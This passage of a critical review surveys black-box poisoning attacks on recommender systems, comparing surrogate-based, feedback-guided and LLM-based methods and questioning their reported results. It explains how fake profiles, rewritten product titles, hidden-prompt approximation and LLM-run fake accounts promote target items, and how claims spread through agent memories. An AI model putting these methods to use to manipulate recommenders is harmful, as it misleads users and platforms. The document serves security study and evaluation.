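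When LightGCN was the surrogate, SharpAP again improved all five attacks on all five victims. RevAdv's HR@20 rose from 0.0532 to 0.0608 on LightGCN itself and from 0.0182 to 0.0214 on SGL. However, the HR and NDCG results for RevAdv with SharpAP on the WRMF and BPR victims match those from the experiment with the WRMF surrogate to four decimal places. Two different surrogates are unlikely to produce the same averages, so this is probably a copying error, and those results shouldn't count as evidence.

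SharpAP with a WRMF surrogate reached 0.0642 on LightGCN, more than either version of RevAdv designed on LightGCN itself. This suggests that overfitting to the wrong model is not the only problem, since RevAdv was designed on the right one. SharpAP may also be a better way of searching for fake profiles, whatever the victim. Tang and colleagues suspected that small errors in the gradient help an attack escape poor solutions, and shifting the parameters, as SharpAP does, could have a similar effect. Shifting them by the same distance in a random direction would test whether the worst-case direction matters.

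Xie and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 throughout, and a moderate radius worked best when they tested different values. But that test measured success on the LightGCN victim, which a real attacker couldn't do before launching the attack. A tester should choose the radius using only models the attacker could train, then keep it fixed for every victim.

### What the bound assumes

Xie and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for better transfer. If the victim's parameters lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, then

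A(victim) ≤ A(surrogate) + ε|g| + Lε²/2,

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. SharpAP approximately minimizes the first two terms on the right, so it lowers a ceiling on the victim's attack loss.

The inequality holds under its assumptions, but the assumption about distance is doubtful. Xie and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on the same data represent users and items in a common space, so their embeddings should be fairly close. But if a recommender scores by inner product, applying the same rotation to all its embeddings leaves its predictions unchanged, so two models can make identical predictions even when their embeddings are far apart.

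For example, a user embedding of (2, 1) and item embeddings of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give scores of 2, 1 and 3. A quarter turn moves the user to (−1, 2) and the items to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), but doesn't change the scores. The two sets of parameters are about 4.2 apart, which is 85 times the radius of 0.05. The training loss that Xie and colleagues use for the surrogate depends only on the scores and the lengths of the embeddings, so it is the same for both versions. Two copies of WRMF trained from different random starts could therefore recommend the same items and still violate the assumption.

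This problem has a partial fix. The attack loss also depends only on scores, so rotating the victim model doesn't change it. The bound therefore requires only that some rotation of the victim be close to the surrogate. A tester who owns both models can find the best rotation and measure the remaining distance.

That distance is unlikely to be below 0.05 for different kinds of recommender, because 0.05 is tiny for such large models. With 64 numbers per embedding, the MovieLens model has almost 600,000 parameters, so a shift of 0.05, spread evenly, changes each by less than 0.0001. BPR is also trained only to rank some items above others, while WRMF is trained to produce scores close to 0 or 1, so their scores can be on quite different scales.

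The bound therefore supports only the conclusion that the attack should survive very small changes to the surrogate. It does not cover a switch from WRMF to LightGCN, for which the evidence is entirely experimental.

Xie and colleagues plot the attack loss around the trained surrogate and find a smoother surface with SharpAP. But the random noise they describe adding for the plot is thousands of times larger than the radius, so the plot gives little evidence about the neighbourhood that the bound covers.

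### Other routes and the data they need

An attacker can also reduce the dependence on one surrogate by using several, or by learning from other platforms' data.

| Method | Interactions the attacker needs | Feedback from the victim during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SharpAP | All of the victim's | None |
| LOKI | All of the victim's | None |
| CopyAttack+ | Those of a platform that shares items with the victim | Ranked lists for 50 accounts |
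| PC-Attack | Any public dataset, plus up to 10% of the victim's | None |

With several surrogates, the attacker minimizes either the average of their attack losses or the largest one. Under either rule, the attacker would choose the second set of fake profiles in the example at the start of this section, because it averages 7% across the two recommenders instead of 6% and its weaker result is also better. The surrogates can have different architectures, a kind of variation that small changes to one model's parameters can't reproduce. The main drawback is the extra training, which roughly doubles with two similar surrogates.

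*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LOKI, which learns by trial and error on a simulator containing recommender models, then uses the resulting fake data on the real victim. LOKI estimates the effect of the fake data with influence functions to avoid retraining those models after every attempt. It beat existing methods against four recommenders on two datasets.

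Agate, Lo Re and colleagues object in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO* (2025) that LOKI needs all the training data and that influence functions take too much computation for large neural models. Xie and colleagues didn't compare SharpAP with a group of surrogates, so it's unclear which transfers better for the same computing time. A fair test would keep at least one type of recommender out of the group and use it only as a victim.

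### A surrogate from a related platform

*Adversarial Attacks for Black-Box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-Domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces CopyAttack+, an extension of CopyAttack. The attacker controls 50 accounts and uses the victim's recommendations to those accounts to learn which copied profiles work. A surrogate matrix-factorization model, trained on the source platform's data, provides a second source of feedback.

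The attacker can practise on the surrogate first and then continue on the victim, or learn from both at once. In the joint version, the reward for each copied profile is

reward = hit ratio on the victim + λ × hit ratio on the surrogate,

where λ sets the surrogate's influence. Since the surrogate has already learned from the original profile, the attacker randomly adds or drops about 1% of its items before testing it there.

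The table shows HR@20 with at most 30 copied profiles. The victim is a graph-based recommender that takes new users into account without retraining, and the targets are items with fewer than ten interactions.

| Victim's data | Source | No attack | CopyAttack | Practice first | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-10M | Flixster | 0.0378 | 0.2596 | 0.2671 | 0.2917 |
| MovieLens-20M | Netflix | 0.0461 | 0.2704 | 0.2737 | 0.2844 |
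| Book-Crossing | Amazon Books | 0.1780 | 0.2926 | 0.3021 | 0.3289 |

CopyAttack achieved most of the effect without the surrogate. Joint training increased the gain over no attack by 14% on MovieLens-10M, 6% on MovieLens-20M and 32% on Book-Crossing. Fan and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, but one of their checks suggests the variation may be large. Without the 1% change to the profiles, the joint version scored 0.2542 on MovieLens-20M, below the 0.2704 of CopyAttack with no surrogate.

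They also don't report how the attack performs when it learns from the surrogate alone, which would directly test transfer between platforms.

The source must contain the target item, so the attack can't target a product sold only on the victim's platform. The copied profiles, though taken from real users, are also unusually long. On MovieLens-10M, they averaged 683 items, while the platform's own users averaged 23. Thirty copied profiles therefore added about 20,000 interactions, almost 5% of the dataset.

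Agate and colleagues also train a surrogate on a related platform, using MovieLens and Netflix data. With 3% fake users, their attack reached an HR@10 of about 0.25 on NeuMF, compared with 0.095 for profiles that pair the target with popular items. The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker needs. In the abstract, the attacker learns only from the surrogate, but in a later section the attacker refines the policy using the victim's recommendations. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack transfers without feedback. The paper also compares the attack with only two simple heuristics, not with CopyAttack.

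### Learning from public interaction graphs

PC-Attack, the method in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, trains a neural network on the graph of a public dataset, Yelp by default, to recognize patterns in how users and items connect. The network learns to match two descriptions of the same node's surroundings, one from random walks and one from a list of the node's neighbours and their neighbours. Because the network never uses the identity of a user or item, the attacker can apply it to another platform's graph even if the two platforms share no users or items.

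The attacker then collects a small part of the victim's data, starting from a popular item and moving to its users and their other items. The attacker also needs to know who has interacted with the target item and roughly how many users and items the platform has. PC-Attack adjusts the embeddings of these users and items to imitate a successful attack, in which the target resembles every other item and its users resemble everyone else. It then identifies the users who would be most interested in the target after this adjustment, and fills the fake profiles with items common among them, plus some popular items.

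The experiments cover seven victim models on three datasets, with 50 fake profiles each time. With at most 10% of the victim's data, PC-Attack beat all seven earlier attacks in 8 of the 21 cases, although those attacks had all the data. The table gives HR@50 for five cases that show the range. Tools is an Amazon dataset, and CDAE and VAE are autoencoders.

| Dataset | Victim | Random profiles | Best earlier attack | PC-Attack, up to 10% of data | PC-Attack, all data |
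|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | CDAE | 0.5954 | 0.6270 | 0.7810 | 0.7505 |
| Automotive | VAE | 0.0965 | 0.1196 | 0.1559 | 0.1238 |
| Tools | LightGCN | 0.0273 | 0.1603 | 0.2064 | 0.0456 |
| Tools | NCF | 0.8827 | 0.9017 | 0.1988 | 0.7749 |
| Tools | VAE | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.9669 | 0.9916 |

PC-Attack is not reliable across victim models. On NCF with the Tools data, it did far worse than random profiles. In 10 of the 21 cases, it did better with a tenth of the data than with all of it, so either the results vary a lot between runs or the method makes poor use of extra data.

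The hit ratios are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report them for the victims before the attack. A 50-item list is long for FilmTrust, which has only 721 items, and 50 fake profiles amount to 6% of its users. Two of the earlier attacks, AUSH and Segment, have identical results in all 21 cases, so at least one set is probably wrong.

It's also unclear how much the public graph contributes. Training on Yelp, Automotive or Tools gave similar results on FilmTrust, with HR@50 for WRMF at 0.494, 0.508 and 0.475. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* takes this as a sign that different platforms share the same patterns, but the results would look much the same if the attack relied mostly on the victim's own data. Running the attack with an untrained network would distinguish the two explanations, but the reported experiments don't include that test.

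## Attacks guided by the victim's responses, without a copy of the model

An attacker who can see the victim's recommendations may not need a surrogate. They can add a few fake profiles, see how the recommendations change, and use the result to design the next few. The attack doesn't have to transfer between models, because every observation comes from the victim. But each trial uses up fake accounts, and a poisoning trial usually gives no result until the platform retrains.

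### Learning from rewards

Most attacks of this kind use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and it eventually receives a reward, a number that measures success. In a poisoning attack, the state is usually the fake profile built so far, and an action adds one item to it. The reward is the share of the attacker's observer accounts that see the target once the profile is in the victim's data. The agent's policy is the probability it gives each action in each state, and training raises the probability of actions that led to higher rewards than usual.

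Suppose the agent is equally likely to fill a profile with comedies or thrillers. After a comedy profile, 4 of 50 observer accounts see the target, so the reward is 0.08. After a thriller profile, 10 of them see it, so the reward is 0.20. The average is 0.14, so training makes thrillers more likely and comedies less likely. But if the comedy profile was still in the victim's data during the second trial, the 0.20 reflects both profiles.

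Song, Li and colleagues (2020) applied this idea in *PoisonRec*, whose agent chooses the behaviour of fake users and learns only from rewards that an outsider could observe. The agent must choose among thousands of items at every step, so *PoisonRec* arranges them in a binary tree. Picking one of the 3,416 films in MovieLens-1M then takes about 12 two-way choices. Song and colleagues tested the attack on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets and report good results on various recommenders.

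### Copying and trimming real profiles

*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced CopyAttack, which copies real profiles from another platform and leaves the agent much less to decide. The agent picks a profile by moving down a tree of clusters, from broad groups of similar users to a single user, skipping profiles without the target item. A second policy then sets how much of the profile to keep, from 10% to 100%, in a window around the target. If the target is fifth in a profile of ten items, keeping 50% leaves the third to seventh items.

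The attacker reads the recommendations of 50 observer accounts after every three copied profiles it injects. With a limit of 30 profiles, one pass takes up to ten rounds and 500 recommendation lists. Fan and colleagues don't report how many passes the training took. If it took several, the attacker would also need a way to return the victim to its clean state between passes.

The table shows HR@20 for versions of the attack with parts removed. The source platforms are again Flixster and Netflix.

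| Profiles copied | MovieLens-10M | MovieLens-20M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0378 | 0.0461 |
| Random | 0.0391 | 0.0468 |
| Random among those with the target, untrimmed | 0.1166 | 0.0581 |
| Random among those with the target, 70% kept | 0.1772 | 0.1006 |
| Chosen by the agent, untrimmed | 0.0857 | 0.0655 |
| Chosen and trimmed by the agent (CopyAttack) | 0.2596 | 0.2704 |

When CopyAttack's agent could not shorten the profiles it chose, its choices did worse than random ones on MovieLens-10M and only slightly better on MovieLens-20M. Learning was worthwhile only when the agent could also shorten the profiles. Random profiles shortened to 70% of their length, without any feedback, achieved 63% of CopyAttack's gain on MovieLens-10M and 24% on MovieLens-20M.

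### Using public facts about items

CopyAttack needs a second platform that carries the same items. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses public facts about the items instead. Its method, KGAttack, starts from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "James Cameron directed *Avatar*". Two films with the same director are two links apart in this graph.

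KGAttack builds each fake profile around the target. To add an item, the agent chooses an "anchor", either the target or an item already in the profile, then picks from a pool of 50 or 200 items within two links of the anchor. The pool limits the agent's options and favours items related to the target, which may help the victim model associate them with it.

The agent receives a reward only when the profiles are complete and in the victim's data:

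r = (1/n) × [h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ],

where n is the number of observer accounts and hᵢ is 1 if the target appears in the top k recommended to account i, and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore the average hit ratio over the observers. With 50 observers and the target in 20 of their lists, r is 0.4. All earlier steps get a reward of zero.

The attacker can add up to 75 fake users and queries the 50 observers after every three, which makes 25 rounds and 1,250 recommendation lists. Profiles in the MovieLens experiments contain 16 items, so the attacker has only one number per round to judge more than 40 item choices. The fake users from early rounds count towards the 75, even though the agent was nearly untrained when it designed them.

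The table gives HR@20 on PinSage, a graph-based recommender that was also CopyAttack's victim.

| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Target with random items | 0.464 | 0.706 | 0.242 |
| Target with random items near it in the graph | 0.398 | 0.862 | 0.282 |
| PoisonRec | 0.610 | 0.930 | 0.442 |
| KGAttack | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.452 |

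Both learning attacks beat the simple rules, but KGAttack's lead over PoisonRec is small on two of the datasets and uncertain on the third. When Chen and colleagues extended the pool one, two, three and four links from the anchor on MovieLens-1M, KGAttack scored 0.648, 0.672, 0.514 and 0.608. This irregular pattern suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, so a lead of 0.062 may be due to chance.

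The hit ratios also greatly overstate the threat. Chen and colleagues ranked the target among about 100 randomly drawn items, following the earlier CopyAttack experiments. A random order would put it in the top 20 about 20% of the time, so CopyAttack's 0.26 is only a little better than chance. Reaching the top 20 of 100 random items corresponds to ranking about 700th or better among the 3,532 films in this MovieLens data, and about 61,000th or better among the books in Book-Crossing, and few users would ever see an item ranked that low.

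This shortcut also made the agent's task easier, because the observers' lists came from the same small sets of candidates. On a service that ranks its whole catalogue, a target that rises from 3,000th to 700th place would still be missing from every top-20 list. The reward would stay at zero, so the agent would get no signal that the target had risen. Before relying on such an attack, a tester should check how often the reward is above zero when the victim ranks the whole catalogue.

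### Estimating a gradient from responses

An attacker who can change an input by tiny amounts can learn more from each response. Product photos can be changed this way, but fake profiles can't, since an item is either in a profile or not. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) consider a seller who uploads photos to a shop whose recommender uses them. An image-recognition network turns each photo into 2,048 numbers called features, which the recommender combines with data on what users bought.

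The seller knows the image network, because such networks are often public, but doesn't know the recommender. By the chain rule,

ds/dp = (ds/df) × (df/dp),

where p stands for the pixels, f for the features and s for the product's score for one user. The seller can compute df/dp at home. To estimate ds/df, the seller uploads slightly altered photos, records how the score changes, and finds the weights on the features that would explain the changes.

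Suppose there are only two features. One altered photo raises the first feature by 0.1, and the score rises by 0.02. Another raises both features by 0.1, and the score falls by 0.01. The score therefore rises by 0.2 per unit of the first feature and falls by 0.3 per unit of the second, so the seller should alter the photo to raise the first and lower the second.

With 2,048 features, an exact answer requires 2,048 altered photos per step. Cohen and colleagues used 32 photos per step in their main experiment and chose the smallest weights that fitted the responses. This also worked better than the exact answer, which did not raise the hit ratio, perhaps because it fitted the peculiarities of one set of photos. They stopped after 20 steps, or 640 uploads, because further changes visibly damaged the photo.

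The tests covered three forms of feedback: the product's score, its rank in the whole catalogue, and its rank only when it is in the top 1%. A rank r among N products becomes an approximate score of 1 − r/N. If the product is outside the top 1%, the seller sets up an account with the same history as the target user plus one item that helps bring the product into the top 1%, then corrects for the effect of that item.

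The table shows HR@20 for attacks on individual users whose history the seller knows. VBPR adds photos to BPR, and DeepStyle also uses product categories.

| Dataset | Recommender | White-box | Scores | Full ranking | Top 1% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Clothing | VBPR | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Amazon Clothing | DeepStyle | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Amazon Electronics | VBPR | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
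| Amazon Electronics | DeepStyle | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Hiding the scores barely protected the recommender as long as the seller could see the full ranking. Cutting the ranking to the top 1% helped in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the attack did better when the seller saw less. A seller who sees the full ranking could ignore most of it, so the full-ranking attack was evidently not the best one available. Each figure comes from only 100 pairs of users and products, but a gap of 0.23 is too large to put down to chance.

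Even the most restricted of these sellers sees the top 1% of the Clothing catalogue, about 4,550 products, while most surrogate attacks need only lists of 100. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) objects that a merchant seldom knows a person's whole purchase history. Cohen and colleagues also tried attacks that don't need that history. When the seller targeted the general population and saw only the top 1%, the product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of users.

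### Waiting for the victim to retrain

The recommenders in the photo experiments can score a new photo without retraining, so the seller sees the result as soon as the shop processes the upload. A poisoning attacker normally has to wait for the recommender to be retrained. In their paper on LOKI, Zhang and colleagues say that retraining an online recommender once takes a few hours to days, and they assume that the attacker can't tell when it happens. At one retraining a day, 1,000 trials would take 2.7 years. Reinforcement learning often needs that many, and Cheng and colleagues list its low data efficiency and unstable training among the weaknesses of these attacks.

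Running trials in parallel doesn't solve the problem, because all the fake profiles go into the same retrained model. An attacker who tries ten strategies at once for one target sees only their combined effect. Genuine users also add data between retrainings, and over several months their activity could easily move the target more than the attack does.

The PinSage experiments don't have to wait for retraining, because PinSage computes the representation of a user or item from its neighbours in the network. A new profile can therefore change the recommendations while the model's parameters stay fixed. Fixed parameters are a realistic assumption for some recommenders, but the results don't carry over to a model like BPR, which has to relearn its embeddings to account for new profiles.

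Chen and colleagues also tested KGAttack on two victims that do retrain, NeuMF and KGCN (which uses a knowledge graph). KGAttack beat nearly all the other attacks on both. At one retraining a day, its 25 rounds would take 25 days, which a patient attacker could manage. But 25 rewards might not teach the agent anything on a full catalogue, where most of them could be zero.

### Training against a simulator

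LOKI avoids the delay because its agent practises on a simulator instead of the victim. The recommenders in the simulator rank items by a weighted vote:

score(i) = −(1/M) × [w₁ × rank₁(i) + … + w_M × rank_M(i)],

where M is the number of models, rank₁(i) is the position of item i in the first model's list, and w₁ is that model's weight. With two models of weight 1, an item ranked 10th and 30th scores −20 and loses to an item ranked 15th by both, which scores −15.

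LOKI's reward is an influence-function estimate of how much a fake sequence would change the target's score. Unlike a hit ratio, it can show progress while the target is still far down the list. To reduce the number of actions to choose from, the agent picks a group of similar items at each step, and LOKI draws an item at random from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack, LOKI, on Amazon Beauty data with 22,363 users, adding 3% fake users with 15 interactions each. Against FPMC, a recommender that combines matrix factorization with transitions from one purchase to the next, the targets appeared in the top ten for 5.5% of the intended users. On average, LOKI's display rate was more than eight times that of the best simple rule. But the attack used about 670 fake accounts to reach roughly one of the 20 intended users per target.

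LOKI avoids the delay by training its agent on a simulator built from surrogate models, so the attack still has to transfer to the victim. The test of transfer may have been easy. Zhang and colleagues write that they hid the victim from the attacker, but also that the simulator combined "all the methods", which could include the victim's own type of model. LOKI also requires every user's history, while PoisonRec and KGAttack learn from the recommendations made to the attacker's own accounts.

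Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the models' weights so that the simulator resembles the victim, although they set the weights by hand when computing rewards. A few dozen real responses from the victim might be enough to choose good weights for a handful of models, even if they are far too few to train an agent.

### A group of language-model agents

An attacker can also try to learn from fewer trials by starting with an agent that has some prior knowledge of the task. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with an attack called AGAS, in which a language model coordinates a group of fake users, each also run by a language model. The victims are ordinary recommenders that learn from interactions.

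In each of up to 18 rounds, the coordinator gives every fake user one of four roles: exploring how the recommender responds, promoting the target, rating ordinary items as cover, or doing nothing. It then checks how the target's average rank has changed in the lists returned to some of the fake users, typically those that haven't rated the target, because the recommender leaves out items a user has already rated.

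The coordinator also uses the early responses to guess the victim's broad model family, without having to copy the victim. If direct ratings of the target improve its rank, AGAS treats the victim as a model like matrix factorization and keeps promoting the target directly. Otherwise, it assumes the victim is graph-based and looks for items that connect the target to receptive users.

Nguyen and colleagues tested AGAS on six datasets and eleven types of recommender, including LightGCN, NGCF and SimGCL. It outperformed every other attack on unpopular targets in all the reported combinations of dataset and recommender. The table gives HR@10 for some of these combinations. GMF is a neural version of matrix factorization, and AgentAttack uses a language model to choose among fake profiles made by older methods.

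| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Random | PoisonRec | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | BPR | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 0.0134 | 0.0136 | 0.0400 |
| MovieLens-1M | GMF | 0.0009 | 0.0024 | 0.0076 | 0.0088 | 0.0226 |
| Amazon | BPR | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0058 | 0.0057 | 0.0161 |
| Netflix | NeuMF | 0.0007 | 0.0020 | 0.0057 | 0.0069 | 0.0196 |

Here the target competes with every item the user hasn't interacted with, and PoisonRec's HR@10 on MovieLens-1M is below 1%. In the KGAttack experiments, which rank the target against about 100 items, PoisonRec's HR@10 on the same dataset is 13.8%. The victims differ, but the smaller set of competing items probably accounts for much of the gap.

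The size of AGAS's advantage over AgentAttack is uncertain. AGAS scored nearly three times as high on MovieLens-100K in the main comparison, but when Nguyen and colleagues ran both attacks with each of six language models, it led by only 17% to 20%. With Claude Opus 4.5, for example, AGAS scored 0.0415 and AgentAttack 0.0352. Even with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, AgentAttack scored 0.0186, more than its 0.0136 in the main comparison. The two comparisons may use different datasets or victims, but a tester would need to rerun the baselines before concluding that coordination triples the effect.

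Similar caution applies to the detection results. On MovieLens-100K, one detector's accuracy fell from 0.918 against AgentAttack to 0.385 against AGAS. As with IndirectAD, a defender who noticed that the detector was wrong more often than right could reverse its verdicts, raising its accuracy to 0.615.

It's also unclear how far AGAS eases the feedback problem. Nguyen and colleagues call their procedure "offline transfer" and train the evaluated victims from scratch after the attack is complete, but they don't say which model returns the lists between rounds. If it is a separate model that updates quickly, AGAS relies on a stand-in for the victim, much as LOKI does. If it is the victim, each round has to wait for retraining, as in any other poisoning attack, and 18 rounds would take 18 days at one retraining a day. The reported running time of about 24 minutes would then leave out almost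 all the time the attack needs.

Eighteen rounds is still far fewer than 1,000, and the coordinator doesn't need training before it starts. But AGAS needs the target's rank, which a short list doesn't show until the target is nearly at the top. An experiment that gave AGAS only top-ten lists from a victim that retrains once a day would test whether it can still work.

### When to search without a surrogate

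Searching with the victim's responses works best when the victim responds immediately, as with profile pollution, attacks on photos, and recommenders like PinSage that take in new users without retraining. It also suits systems with several ranking stages or hidden business rules. A surrogate trained on recommendation lists may fail to copy these, but the search optimizes what users finally see.

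A tester who owns the victim can also use this search for poisoning. If a small model retrains in a minute, 1,000 trials take less than 17 hours, and the tester can reset the model after each one. The result shows what an attacker with unlimited retraining could achieve. To estimate the threat from an outsider, the tester should repeat the search with only as many retrainings and as long a recommendation list as an outsider would get, and report both results.

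The number of targets also matters. KGAttack used 1,250 lists per target on MovieLens-1M, while Yue and colleagues collected a million to train one surrogate. The surrogate needs fewer lists only beyond about 800 targets, so an attacker promoting a single product has good reason to skip it. But the surrogate's lists come from queries, which needn't change the victim, whereas each of KGAttack's 25 rounds adds fake users and may require a retraining. For poisoning a recommender that retrains daily and shows only a short list, even an imperfect surrogate is usually more practical, because it lets the attacker see the target's score change long before any user sees the target.

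## Recommenders built on language models

A recommender built on a language model takes item titles and descriptions as input, with or without ID numbers. The platform turns a user's history into text, puts an instruction in front of it and has the model predict the next item. Attackers can also use language models to invent queries or run fake accounts against any recommender, but this section covers attacks on recommenders that contain one.

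Sellers write their own product titles and descriptions, so they control part of the model's input without needing fake accounts. The system prompt, which contains the platform's instructions to the model, is another part of the victim that outsiders can't see. Public language models make it easier to build a surrogate because they already represent the meaning of the words in a title, and some are closely related to the models that platforms use. A threat model for such a system should therefore also specify whether the attacker knows the prompt and which text or images the attacker can edit.

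### Promotion without knowing the prompt

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present an attack called PUDA in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, parameters or prompt, but sees some of the platform's interactions (20% in the experiments). The attacker can rewrite the target items' titles, create fake accounts and send the victim a limited number of queries, which return recommendations without probabilities.

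To approximate the hidden prompt, the attacker has GPT-4o run an evolutionary search:

1. Show GPT-4o real histories, each with the item the user chose next, and have it propose instructions that could lead from one to the other.
2. Give each instruction to the surrogate and measure how often the surrogate predicts the user's real next item.
3. Combine the two best instructions and reword other good ones.
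4. Keep the best instruction so far, score the new ones, and repeat until the best score stops rising.

Step 2 compares the surrogate's predictions with what users did, rather than with the victim's recommendations, so the search finds a prompt that makes a good recommender. If the platform's prompt told the model to favour new arrivals, the search would be unlikely to find that instruction. The order of the steps is also unclear, because the surrogate is used to score the prompts but is itself trained with the winning one.

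The attacker uses the victim's answers only to train the surrogate. It alters each known history by swapping items, deleting some or keeping only a part, then submits the altered version to the victim once and treats the answer as correct. The surrogate learns from both these answers and the real interactions.

Zhao and colleagues don't give a number for the query limit. If the attacker sees a fifth of the users and alters each history once, the attack needs about 1,200 queries on their GoodReads data and 8,000 on Beauty. Applying all three alterations to every history would triple both numbers.

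Once the surrogate is trained, GPT-4o rewrites the target's title to resemble those of popular items and of items that the surrogate often recommends. The attacker also builds fake histories. Each starts with a popular item, and at each step the attacker adds the candidate that makes the history's text most similar to the average real history. The targets are always among the candidates, but the published rule gives them no preference, so a fake history might not contain a target.

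The attack limits how much a title can change, but it doesn't always enforce the limit. For Beauty, the words shared by the original and rewritten titles should make up at least 70% of all the distinct words in the two, but in the paper's printed example they make up about 40%. If no title meets the limit within a set number of attempts, the procedure uses the best one it found. The rewritten title also adds product details, which might not be true of every product.

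### Results and the value of a secret prompt

The victim was SPRec, an existing method for training a language model to recommend items, applied to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The surrogate was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The attacker promoted five of the least popular items with 2% fake users.

The table shows HR@50 in per cent, so 0.09 means nine users in 10,000. The "random order" column gives the chance that a given item would appear in the top 50 if the victim ranked its whole catalogue at random. The simpler attacks add typing errors or stray punctuation to the title. On Beauty and Steam, the best of them also use fake users with random items.

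| Dataset | Random order | No attack | Best simpler attack | PUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| GoodReads | 1.232 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Steam | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.147 | 0.164 |

On Beauty and Steam, PUDA raised very unpopular items to roughly the exposure they would get in a random order, but on GoodReads they stayed far below that level. If the percentages cover all users, the attack reached about 25 people on Beauty with 805 fake accounts, 4 on GoodReads with 121, and 24 on Steam with about 600. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that HR@10 on Beauty rose 3.9-fold, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. HR@10 on GoodReads stayed at zero.

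On two of the three datasets, attacks without a surrogate achieved most of PUDA's effect. On GoodReads, stray punctuation matched PUDA without any fake users, and on Steam, punctuation plus random fake users achieved 79% of PUDA's gain. PUDA had a clear advantage only on Beauty, where the best simpler attack achieved 22% of its gain. Small differences deserve little weight because at least one result is wrong. PUDA's NDCG@10 on Beauty is slightly higher than its HR@10, which is impossible when a hit contributes at most 1 to NDCG.

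It's also unclear how much a secret prompt protects the platform. PUDA's prompt search gave higher agreement and hit ratios than two other automatic methods on all three datasets, but the comparison doesn't include a plain handwritten instruction or the victim's real prompt. If a handwritten instruction did nearly as well as the real prompt, hiding the prompt would barely slow an attacker. The experiments lack an attack designed on the victim, so we can't calculate what share of the white-box gain the surrogate-based attack achieves. And since the surrogate and victim came from the same family, the results provide little evidence about transfer to a different kind of language model.

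### Recovering private inputs

Inversion attacks reconstruct a model's input from its output. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (August 2025) used them to recover private inputs from recommenders built on language models. This leak is more serious than a copied ranking because the input text contains the user's history and may contain personal details.

However, the attack needs the model's output logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A single prediction can produce tens of thousands of these scores, and a ranked list contains none of them. Two users with different histories could get the same ten recommendations but would almost certainly produce different logits. The result therefore applies to someone who can read the logits, such as an insider or a customer of an interface that returns scores.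 It doesn't show that PUDA's attacker, or anyone else who sees only lists, could recover a user's history.

### Choosing a model to write the attack

An attacker can also use a language model to write text, without training it to copy the victim. In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of this model matters. They attacked three recommenders, AgentCF, AgentSEQ and AgentRAG, which keep a written memory for every user and item. After each interaction, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the memories of the user and the item involved.

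The attacker is a merchant who can edit one product's description and control five fake users among 100 real ones. The helper model summarizes why people like popular products, then rewrites the description to include those reasons. Each fake user makes up to six interactions, moving from popular items to the target in plausible steps. The victim recommender may then copy claims from the description into a fake user's memory, then into another item's memory, and so on until they reach real users.

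To measure this spread, Hao and colleagues planted distinctive phrases in one artificial user's memory and removed that user after the first round. By the fifth round, the phrases had reached 38% of real users, compared with 2% when nobody had planted them. A merchant can't write directly to a memory, so the experiment measures only how far a claim spreads once it is in one.

The table shows the share of real users who had the target in their top 20.

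| Dataset | Victim | Llama 3 as helper | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | AgentCF | 0.151 | 0.333 | 0.374 |
| CDs | AgentSEQ | 0.160 | 0.283 | 0.465 |
| CDs | AgentRAG | 0.170 | 0.364 | 0.545 |
| Movies | AgentCF | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.240 |
| Movies | AgentSEQ | 0.150 | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| Movies | AgentRAG | 0.160 | 0.270 | 0.380 |
| Average | | 0.155 | 0.267 | 0.384 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't depend on a match between helper and victim, since the target got some exposure with all three helpers. But they don't report the target's exposure without an attack, so some of these scores may not be gains. The target competed with about 100 items, so a random order would put it in the top 20 about 20% of the time, which is higher than every score with Llama 3. The strongest rival attack in each setting averaged 0.199, which is also higher than VirusCascade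 with Llama 3.

GPT-4o did best in all six settings, but it is also the model most closely related to GPT-4o-mini, which the victims run on. It may have written better descriptions, or descriptions that happened to suit GPT-4o-mini. Telling these apart would require victims that run on other models. The scores are also coarse. Nearly all the CDs scores are multiples of 1/99, so each probably represents a single target item and about 100 users.

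The number of real users matters at least as much as the helper. VirusCascade's average on CDs fell from 0.46 to 0.12 when five fake users were placed among 500 real users instead of 100.

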